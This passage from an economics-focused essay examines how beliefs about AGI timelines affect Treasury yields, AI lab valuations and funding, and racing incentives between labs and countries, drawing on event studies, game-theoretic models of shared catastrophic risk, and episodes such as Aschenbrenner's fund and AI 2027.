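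A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi tested the link between timelines and yields more directly by ranking all 30 releases, once by the change in the Metaculus date and once by the change in yields, and comparing the rankings. Over the shorter window, the rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Over the longer window it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

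With so few events, a single unusual month could distort the average. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and alarmed investors. Removing any one date makes little difference. When Andrews and Farboodi removed two or three, yields still fell around the releases with an earlier AGI date, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

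Other news is more likely to affect the results when the windows are six or twelve weeks long. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and the fall remained significant for longer maturities. It also stood out when they drew their random dates only from days with events that tend to move bond markets, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. These controls can't account for news that they didn't measure.

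Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. Some people outside the AI companies did have early access to models. The evaluation group METR had GPT-4.5 a week before the public, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. It is less clear that enough bond traders knew about the models to move one of the largest markets in the world, and the early fall could have a different cause.

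A separate study, Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026), found movement in the same direction over much shorter windows. It looked only at the day before, the day of and the day after each of 26 AI releases. It used bond prices to estimate the natural rate of interest in four ways. This is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Across all the releases, the four estimates fell by totals ranging from 23 to 35 basis points. The statistical evidence was modest, with three of the four declines significant at the 10 per cent level or better.

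They also corrected the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Andrews and Farboodi give as 30 January 2025. Google's changelog lists it as 11 December 2024, seven weeks earlier. One wrong date in 30 is unlikely to overturn the result, but it shows how much judgement goes into dating a model's release.

Over the whole period, the same estimates of the natural rate rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021. A Reuters column attributes higher yields partly to AI, citing the enormous sums companies are investing and the productivity growth investors hope for. AI could have raised yields even though they fell around model releases, because investors could have learned about data-centre spending on other days, from earnings calls and bond sales. But since yields fell around the releases, the releases cannot account for the rise.

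### Explanations for the fall

Chow and colleagues argue that yields should rise on news that AGI is closer. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell. They first interpret this result with a simple model in which the whole economy behaves like one investor. In this model, yields can fall because the investor expects less consumption growth, becomes less certain about that growth, or sees a lower chance of an outcome after which money no longer matters. That outcome could be extinction or unlimited abundance, and a change in the probability of either would affect bond prices in the same way.

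Greater uncertainty should lower interest rates more for distant years than for near ones, because its effects accumulate, but Andrews and Farboodi found that the rates for 11 to 20 years ahead had all fallen by a similar amount. The remaining explanations are lower expected growth and a lower perceived chance of an extreme outcome. The average release would have reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if growth were the whole explanation, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points if that were. The first figure is half the second because Andrews and Farboodi assume a relative risk aversion of 2, so each percentage point of growth changes interest rates by two points.

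Across 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.47 percentage points of annual growth or 2.93 percentage points of annual probability. The first figure would mean that three years of rapid AI progress persuaded investors to cut their forecast of long-run growth by almost one and a half points. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and their model's assumptions implausible.

A lower chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation either. Treasuries and TIPS would be equally worthless if humanity were extinct or abundance were unlimited, so a change in the probability of these outcomes should alter both prices by the same percentage. But long-dated Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS around the releases, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of inflation.

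It may be a mistake to treat the economy as one investor. AI might make the owners of shares and data centres much richer while people who hold safe bonds worry about their wages. The bondholders would then save more, and yields would fall even though total growth was rising. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the risk-free interest rate drops to nearly zero. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found the opposite. In that model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, which raises interest rates substantially beforehand. Economic theory alone therefore does not settle which way yields should move.

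Andrews and Farboodi cite a related explanation from work by Ricardo Caballero, in which the profits of an AI boom go mainly to households that save a large share of any extra wealth and put some of it into government bonds. This explanation is more optimistic, because everyone's consumption could be rising. But if releases suddenly made wealthy investors richer, share prices should have risen too, and neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia rose consistently. The gains could have gone to owners of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares had no daily market price. Christensen and Rudebusch also looked at savings rates more broadly and found no evidence for this explanation.

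Treasuries might instead have become safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth raises the government's tax revenue far more than its spending. According to rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, which stands at about $32 trillion. If investors fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 70 basis points. In proportion, yields would fall by ten basis points if investors expected only about 0.014 points of extra growth, a far more believable change in expectations than those in the single-investor model.

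The calculation depends on Congress keeping an AI windfall instead of cutting taxes. Congress passed large tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s, and Lustig, Kung and Paron see a risk that it would do so again.

Some evidence also counts against the fiscal explanation. The price of insurance against an American government default did not change consistently around the releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened when the AGI date moved closer, but it did not. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate are designed to exclude the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. Those estimates still fell, so safer debt can explain at most part of the movement.

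Professional investors also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. The bond manager PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, even while raising long-run growth, because people would save more as a precaution and public finances would improve. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of rising uncertainty, so their estimates support the public finance explanation more than the precautionary saving one.

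None of these theories explains why yields fell when the AGI date moved closer but did not rise when it moved further away. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the Metaculus question is too narrow. On a broader Metaculus question, about whether human-level machine intelligence will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the releases with an earlier AGI date. It also rose by 0.5 points around the releases with a later one, so on this measure expectations of AI progress increased even when the AGI date moved further away. Most of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95 per cent after that and had little room to move.

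### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that built them. Other laboratories publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the event study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases, adding models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

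Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases held up better. If the rise is real, the two effects largely cancel out, and investors need not have drastically lowered their growth forecasts.

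Björkegren's results also make it harder to treat yields as a measure of AI timelines. The Metaculus date for AGI shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so yields should have moved the same way around both if investors cared only about when AGI would arrive. When Björkegren sorted the releases as Andrews and Farboodi had, by whether the date moved earlier or later, yields did not clearly differ between the two groups.

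Investors may be responding to who will profit from a model. A closed model mainly benefits its owner, which would fit the theory that wealthy savers put their gains into bonds. An open model gives thousands of other companies a reason to invest, and if they borrow to do so, interest rates should rise. Björkegren suggests borrowing as one of several possible explanations and has no test to distinguish between them.

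## How high valuations can finance the progress they predict

The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on what investors expect of those two companies, whereas bond prices depend on what investors expect of the whole economy. Both companies use the money they raise to build better AI models, so a high enough valuation could help bring about the progress that investors expect.

### What the laboratories are worth and what they earn

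In 2020, OpenAI had just begun to sell access to its language model GPT-3, and Anthropic did not exist. The table shows how investors have since valued both companies and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. The figures up to 2025 come from company announcements or newspaper reports at the time.

| Valuation, $ billions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence |
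|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | | |
| first half of 2023 | 29 | 4 | |
| 2024 | 157 | 18 | 5 |
| March–April 2025 | 300 | 62 | 32 |
| September–October 2025 | 500 | 183 | |
| February 2026 | | 380 | |
| mid-2026 | | 965 | |
| November 2026 | 1,250 | 1,400 | |

OpenAI's latest funding round was still under way in November. The company had completed the first $11 billion and postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a public offering, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The shares briefly traded high enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading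 debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at just over $97, which implies a valuation of about $1.7 trillion.

The two companies have very different financial accounts. The figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Revenue growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
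| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.57 billion |

Dina notes that the revenue figures are not fully comparable. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the sale as its own revenue, but OpenAI excludes its partners' portion of some similar sales. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. Even so, OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Its losses did fall relative to revenue, from $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

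Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that about $80 billion of the loss came from notes that convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the company had to record a larger liability for those notes. The business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year.

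Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, and its valuation rose more than sixfold in between. It had no product, and its founders had said that the first one would be a safe superintelligence. Neither revenue nor the abilities of its own systems can explain that rise, so it is about as close as the period offers to a case where expectations about AI alone raised a company's valuation. Investors may also have been paying for co-founder Ilya Sutskever's reputation, or reacting to progress at other laboratories. The $3 billion is also very little compared with what Anthropic and OpenAI have raised.

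### From a share price to a better model

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. Investors come to expect AGI sooner and pay more for shares in the companies that might build it.
2. Those companies raise more money and buy more compute, the computation used to train and run AI models.
3. More compute makes for better models.
4. Better models persuade people that AGI is closer, and the loop begins again.

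Second, a higher valuation lets a company raise the same sum by selling a smaller share of itself. Anthropic raised its $81 billion by selling less than 6 per cent of the company. At its February valuation of $380 billion, it would have had to sell more than a fifth. In 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, it could not have raised such a sum.

OpenAI depends on this money, since its revenue covers less than half of its costs. Anthropic's dependence is less clear. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its revenue now exceeds its compute costs, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so customers have paid for most of its recent computing. Investors mattered more in 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing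 shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Anthropic's valuation also supports compute commitments it has yet to pay for, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. That is about six times the cash it held before the listing, and about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers would be unlikely to sign such contracts unless they expected Anthropic to grow a great deal or be able to raise much more money.

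Some of the suppliers are also investors. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud division over ten years, according to InterCapital. Even if Amazon invests the full amount, its money will cover less than a third of that spending, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic also has a contract for SpaceX's computing clusters that costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

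How much the extra money speeds up progress depends on the third step. If the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln g years.

| Growth in training compute | 10 times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 4 times a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

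Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a training run 1,000 times as large as the biggest run at the end of 2026. AGI would then arrive in mid-2034 at the slower rate and at the end of 2031 at the faster rate. Generous funding would have brought it forward by two and a half years, even without new ideas.

Moving faster costs more because a company has less time to wait for chips to improve. If each dollar bought 40 per cent more computation every year, that final training run would cost about 79 times as much as today's on the slower path and about 187 times as much on the faster one. Ordinary customers might eventually pay for the slower path, but the faster one is much more likely to need investors who already expect the result.

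If some news moves forecasts of AGI one year closer, the extra funding and better models that follow move them another k years, which leads to a further shift of k² years, and so on. If k is less than 1, this feedback loop levels off at a total shift of 1/(1−k) years. Nobody has measured k, but a value of 0.3 would turn one year into about 1.4, and 0.8 would turn it into five.

The limited evidence suggests that better models do not reliably shorten forecasts, and that shorter forecasts are only weakly linked to higher valuations. The Metaculus date for AGI moved later around 13 of the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. During 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI moved three years later, yet OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion and Anthropic's tripled. Investors may have held much shorter timelines than Metaculus forecasters, but growing sales are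 a more natural explanation for that year's valuations than a general shift towards expecting AGI sooner.

Physical limits weaken the loop further. Klein describes a tight supply of memory and of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, and Amazon's cloud division says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). While chips are scarce, some of the extra money only raises their price. But high prices encourage suppliers to expand, and Klein finds investment rising further up the supply chain, so this limit should ease. Electricity may be harder to expand quickly. The Amazon agreement alone covers up to five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

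Diminishing returns could make the third step fail even if chips and power were plentiful. Each tenfold increase in compute costs far more than the last, but it may not improve a model by as much, and customers may not value the improvement.

The last limit is investors' patience, which now matters even to the richest companies. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) forecasts that capital spending will take up nearly all the operating cash flow of the largest cloud companies in 2026. Once a company has spent its own cash, it has to borrow or sell shares, as Meta is doing with a $35 billion share sale. A fall in its share price then directly raises the cost of financing its next data centre.

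### A boom that outlives its prices

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), the MIT economist Caballero uses a model to argue that AI shares could be both a bubble and a fair reflection of the technology. Investors might pay too much and lose money, but their investment could still change the economy permanently.

The model starts with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is high, building more is profitable, so the capital stock K expands:

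growth rate of K = ψ log q − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices, and δ is the depreciation rate. Caballero's diagrams use an example in which ψ is 0.4 and δ is 0.05. With those values, the capital stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year when q is 1, stays the same when q is about 1.13, and grows by 2.3 per cent a year when q is 1.2.

AI capital does work that people used to do, so as it accumulates, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. In the model, owners accept a lower return as they become wealthier, which makes it cheaper to finance a large capital stock than a small one. More capital normally earns less per unit, but over a middle range AI labour and conventional capital expand together and the return stays flat. The economy is in a steady state when capital earns exactly enough to cover depreciation and satisfy its owners:

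r(K) = q̄ × (δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K))

The left side of the equation is what a unit of capital earns. On the right, q̄ is the value of q at which the capital stock stays constant, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how much owners like to hold wealth. Solving the equation with Caballero's example values gives three steady states.

| Steady state | Capital stock | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.15 | 3.0% |
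| Middle | 1.28 | 2.9% |
| High | 1.51 | 2.6% |

The low state is an economy that barely uses AI. In the high state, AI does much more of the work, and the economy can stay there indefinitely. The middle state is a tipping point between the two.

An economy in the low state cannot reach the high one as long as investors judge returns correctly. A high price today has to be justified by payouts and price rises at every later date, and starting from so little capital, there is no path along which that happens. Investors have to make a mistake. Caballero represents it with a single term, x:

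perceived return = actual return + x

While x is positive, investors overvalue capital, so q rises and companies build. Because the extra return never arrives, investors gradually learn that they were wrong, and x shrinks to x₀ / (1 + h₀t) after t years, where x₀ is the initial error and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. How slowly investors learn matters as much as how optimistic they were at first. An error that starts at eight percentage points with h₀ at 1 falls below one that starts at four points with h₀ at 0.1 after fifteen months.

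The outcome depends on whether enough capital is built before investors learn enough to lose their optimism. If q stayed at 1.2, the capital stock would take four to five years to grow from the low state to the tipping point. If investors remain optimistic for long enough, share prices later drift down but the economy continues to the high state. If they lose faith too early, prices crash and the extra capital wears away. Prices fall in both cases, so a crash in AI shares would not prove that the boom had achieved nothing. Caballero argues that speculation can validate the high state investors expected, but not the prices they paid.

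In the model, investors carry most of the risk. They pay for the construction by consuming less and then lose money when prices correct. Wages in the model never fall below their starting level, even after a failed boom, although workers' share of income shrinks if the boom succeeds.

The model explains how an error could have lasting effects, but it can't show whether the present boom is large enough, because Caballero chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. He assumes that capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, which looks generous given that Wachter and Wachter use 25 per cent for AI equipment. If capital wears out faster, investors' optimism has to sustain more building to reach the same tipping point. Data-centre buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so the right figure for the whole stock is somewhere between the two.

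The variable x measures how far investors overestimate their returns, not when they expect AGI. Investors could overestimate their returns without having any view on AGI, for instance by expecting cloud computing to stay as profitable as it is now. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could also have an x of zero, because they think competition will pass all the gains on to customers. Each unit of AI capital in the model provides a fixed amount of labour, so AI becomes more plentiful but never more capable. Caballero's argument therefore supports the link from valuations to investment, but it is not evidence either way on whether that investment brings AGI any closer.

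His model also predicts that optimism will push interest rates up during the construction phase, and that rates will come down only once the capital is in place. The bond evidence fits this only in part. Long-term real rates have risen since 2020, but Treasury yields fell around major model releases, when optimism about AI should have been growing.

### Promises that are hard to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a more hostile account of the same flow of money. Ordinary hype about a new technology is short-lived because buyers soon find out whether it works. Deep hype is the paper's term for promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can keep attracting money and attention for years.

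Belsunces Gonçalves thinks vagueness is an advantage. When a technology might do anything, its promoters can always respond to disappointment by pointing to another use or a later date, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails, and failure is hard to recover from. Vague promises suit venture capitalists, who look for companies with no immediate profits but a small chance of enormous ones. He thinks the arrangement also has a political purpose, which is to make regulation seem obsolete and present private companies as the rightful managers of humanity's future.

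Shorter timelines should weaken this critique, because a forecast for 2028 can be proved wrong by 2029. In practice, forecasters have faced few consequences for missing their dates. In 2025 Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Amodei now gives a date of around 2028, and in the meantime the company's valuation has risen to more than a trillion dollars. AGI is also still defined so loosely that OpenAI's Brockman and DeepMind's Legg could disagree about whether it had already arrived.

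But investors had good reasons to overlook a late forecast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three and a half times its revenue in the whole of 2025. OpenAI's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general ability had already doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as lacking "clear definition or technical feasibility", but the claim about feasibility now looks much less plausible. His paper is a theoretical analysis of statements by AI leaders. It can show how promises might attract money, but it cannot distinguish investors who believed the promises from those who had looked at the sales figures.

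This reply is limited because revenue shows only that customers find today's models useful, which a company can achieve without being close to AGI. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recent growth partly to aggressive price cuts. The reply also doesn't justify Safe Superintelligence's 2025 valuation, which closely fits the description of deep hype.

Stock-market listings may bring back some of the accountability that Belsunces Gonçalves finds missing. A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus reflects these pressures. Mowshowitz finds that, to sound like a normal business, the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. But he also identifies its core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports its warning that it will lose to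 competitors if it fails to do this. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying for a form of accelerating progress, whether or not they thought of it as AGI.

### The bubble debate

Whether these prices are a bubble depends on future profits. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook estimated it at about 44 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If the margin fell below 35 per cent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 per cent less.

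From the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 50 to 60 per cent a year for four years. The listing price was almost 50 per cent higher. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic would need $500–650 billion, which means growing by about 65 to 75 per cent a year. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in a single quarter, so investors could reach these figures by assuming that growth slows sharply, without forecasting AGI. But growth is already slowing, from 144 per cent in the second quarter, and it's hard to imagine one company selling half a trillion dollars of AI a year unless the models can do a large part of people's work.

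Several episodes in 2026 tested whether funding would fall when investors became nervous. In July, shares in AI chipmakers fell amid doubts about their valuations, and some investors prepared for slower growth in data-centre spending, as Masoni (2026) reported in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Growth had not slowed by the autumn, when the biggest spenders raised their spending plans again.

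In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this fuelled talk of a bubble. The earlier figure had reportedly counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so accounting explained at least part of the gap. OpenAI still raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

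On 19 November, American share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months because of worries about AI, but Anthropic's new shares rose by 17 per cent. An analyst quoted by CBS News was not surprised by the jump or the volatility, given how widely opinions differ about the company's future profits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an interest in saying so because he has shares of his own to sell.

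All these shocks were brief, and none cut off a major laboratory's funding, so they are little guide to the effects of a long slump. A long slump would probably affect the laboratories unevenly. The first $11 billion of OpenAI's new round is about equal to its adjusted operating loss for one quarter, so without more funding OpenAI would soon have to buy less compute or charge its customers more. Anthropic had more than $200 billion after its listing, and its business roughly broke even, so it could keep building for some time after investors lost confidence.

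## How the belief that rivals are close speeds up development

Investors' money lets a laboratory build faster, but some laboratories and governments also hurry because they think a rival is close behind. In a race, each side's best speed depends on how near it thinks the other side is to the goal. Two companies that build quickly because customers are waiting are not racing in this sense, since each would build just as quickly if the other went out of business.

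### When racing pays

Suppose two countries, A and B, are equally far from AGI. Each must decide whether to race for the next year or keep a careful pace. The first to get AGI wins 100 points, and the other wins nothing. A country that races loses 10 points through spending and accidents. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

A country that races alone gets a head start, which is worth more the closer AGI is. If AGI is 20 years away, the other country has plenty of time to catch up, so the racer's chance of winning might rise only to 53 per cent. If AGI is three years away, it might rise to 80 per cent. The racer's average payoff also depends on the cost of racing, which is subtracted from the expected gain.

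| Choices | AGI 20 years away | AGI 3 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| Only A races | A 43, B 47 | A 70, B 20 |
| Only B races | A 47, B 43 | A 20, B 70 |
| Both race | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 |

If AGI is 20 years away, country A does better by being careful, whatever B does. If it is three years away, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 40 points each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table with the same ordering of payoffs to represent the view it opposes. The two countries would also race if AGI were 20 years away but they believed it was three.

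The result also depends on how many points a country loses by racing. If it lost more than 30 instead of 10, both countries would do better to be careful even with three years to go. A sufficiently dangerous technology might therefore stop countries from racing.

### A danger that both sides share

Standard investment theory supports that expectation. A company considering an expensive, irreversible project can often learn more by waiting, and waiting is worth more when a mistake would cost more. Having a rival makes waiting less attractive because the rival might take the prize. But in the usual models a failed project hurts only the company that attempted it, so a cautious company can let its rival fail first.

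Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AGI is different because a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could harm everybody. In the model, V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is the damage each side suffers if it is not, and I is the cost of deploying it. The loser of the race gets a share S of the value. A side's expected payoff is:

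if it deploys first: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

if its rival deploys first: SπV − (1−π)D

The expected damage, (1−π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Each side prefers to go first as soon as V exceeds I / ((1−2S)π), however large D is. A side with no rival would compare deploying with not deploying, and would wait until V exceeded (I + (1−π)D) / ((1−S)π). A planner who cared about both sides would count the damage twice and wait even longer.

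Suppose that deployment costs 1, AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the loser gets nothing. AGI would then have to be worth at least this much before each decision-maker deployed it:

| Decision-maker | Damage of 20 to each side | Damage of 100 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| A side that expects its rival to deploy | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A side with no rival | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| A planner for both sides | 11.25 | 51.25 |

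Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". In this range, a side expects to lose by deploying AGI but to lose even more if its rival deploys it. Making the catastrophe five times worse widens the region but doesn't make either side more cautious.

The first two rows also show the effect of belief alone. The AI system and its dangers are the same in both, but a country that thinks its rival is ready will accept a far greater risk than one that thinks its rival is years behind.

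A side that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, and the damage from a catastrophe is 20, its threshold falls from 1.25 to zero. In this case, the greater the damage, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified their own work on AGI partly by pointing to less responsible competitors, though they cannot all be right that their own laboratory is the safest.

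Tan's result assumes that the catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, that the winner would take nearly everything, and that AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. More importantly, it assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys at once. It therefore leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys and both spend the time on safety research. If that were possible, waiting would reduce the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

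Tan defends this last assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which countries choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan's model is therefore a better guide to the last weeks of a race than to whether two countries several years from AGI have to start one.

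### How a lead affects safety

In an older model, the danger of a disaster can do more to restrain competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of causing a disaster.

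If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent risk. Lower enmity also reduces the risk a team accepts. With a lead of 0.4, a team accepts a 60 per cent risk when its enmity is 1, but only 20 per cent when it is 0.5.

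In the older model, a team that cuts its own safety work makes disaster more likely, but in Tan's main model, one side's restraint does not reduce the risk because an equally dangerous rival takes its place. Whether a frightening forecast slows a laboratory down may therefore depend on whether its managers think their restraint would reduce the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 face no risk if neither knows any team's capability, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if both know both. A leader who can see a close competitor has a reason to cut corners. Tan likewise expects reliable monitoring to make a race less intense while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a final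 sprint once one of them gets close.

### From an essay to a hedge fund

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for treating AGI as a race. His 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, predicted that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would soon follow. Within three weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) brought its main claims to a general audience, including the claim that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months without better security.

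The essay influenced investors. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, pointed out in a reply that Aschenbrenner was already raising money for a fund based on the essay's thesis. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, started with about $225 million from backers including the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, put its size at $1.5 billion in October 2025, and it later managed more than $20 billion. An investor told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had pitched the fund on the enormous impact AGI would have on the world economy.

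The fund bought shares in data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), those shares fell sharply in July 2026 and the fund lost 67 per cent in a month, though it was still up 80 per cent for the year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund had borrowed heavily, with leverage of about four to one. At that ratio, a 17 per cent fall in its holdings would lose two-thirds of its investors' money. The loss is therefore better evidence about the effects of borrowing than about when AGI will arrive. Within about a week, the fund placed a new $400 million bet.

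People invested in this fund because of a forecast, so it is one of the period's clearest examples of belief affecting investment. Its effect on the speed of AI development is less clear. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers, and the companies benefit only indirectly, because the purchases raise the price at which they can sell new shares. Even $20 billion is small compared with the roughly $800 billion that the five largest spenders expected to invest in 2026.

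### The race in Washington

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely (2024) criticised the Commission for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

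*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote it as a month-by-month story in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. They meant it as a prediction and a warning, and in one of its two endings the race leads to human extinction. (They have since revised their dates.)

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried about AI. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The same fear of a rival drives the race in the paper's scenario.

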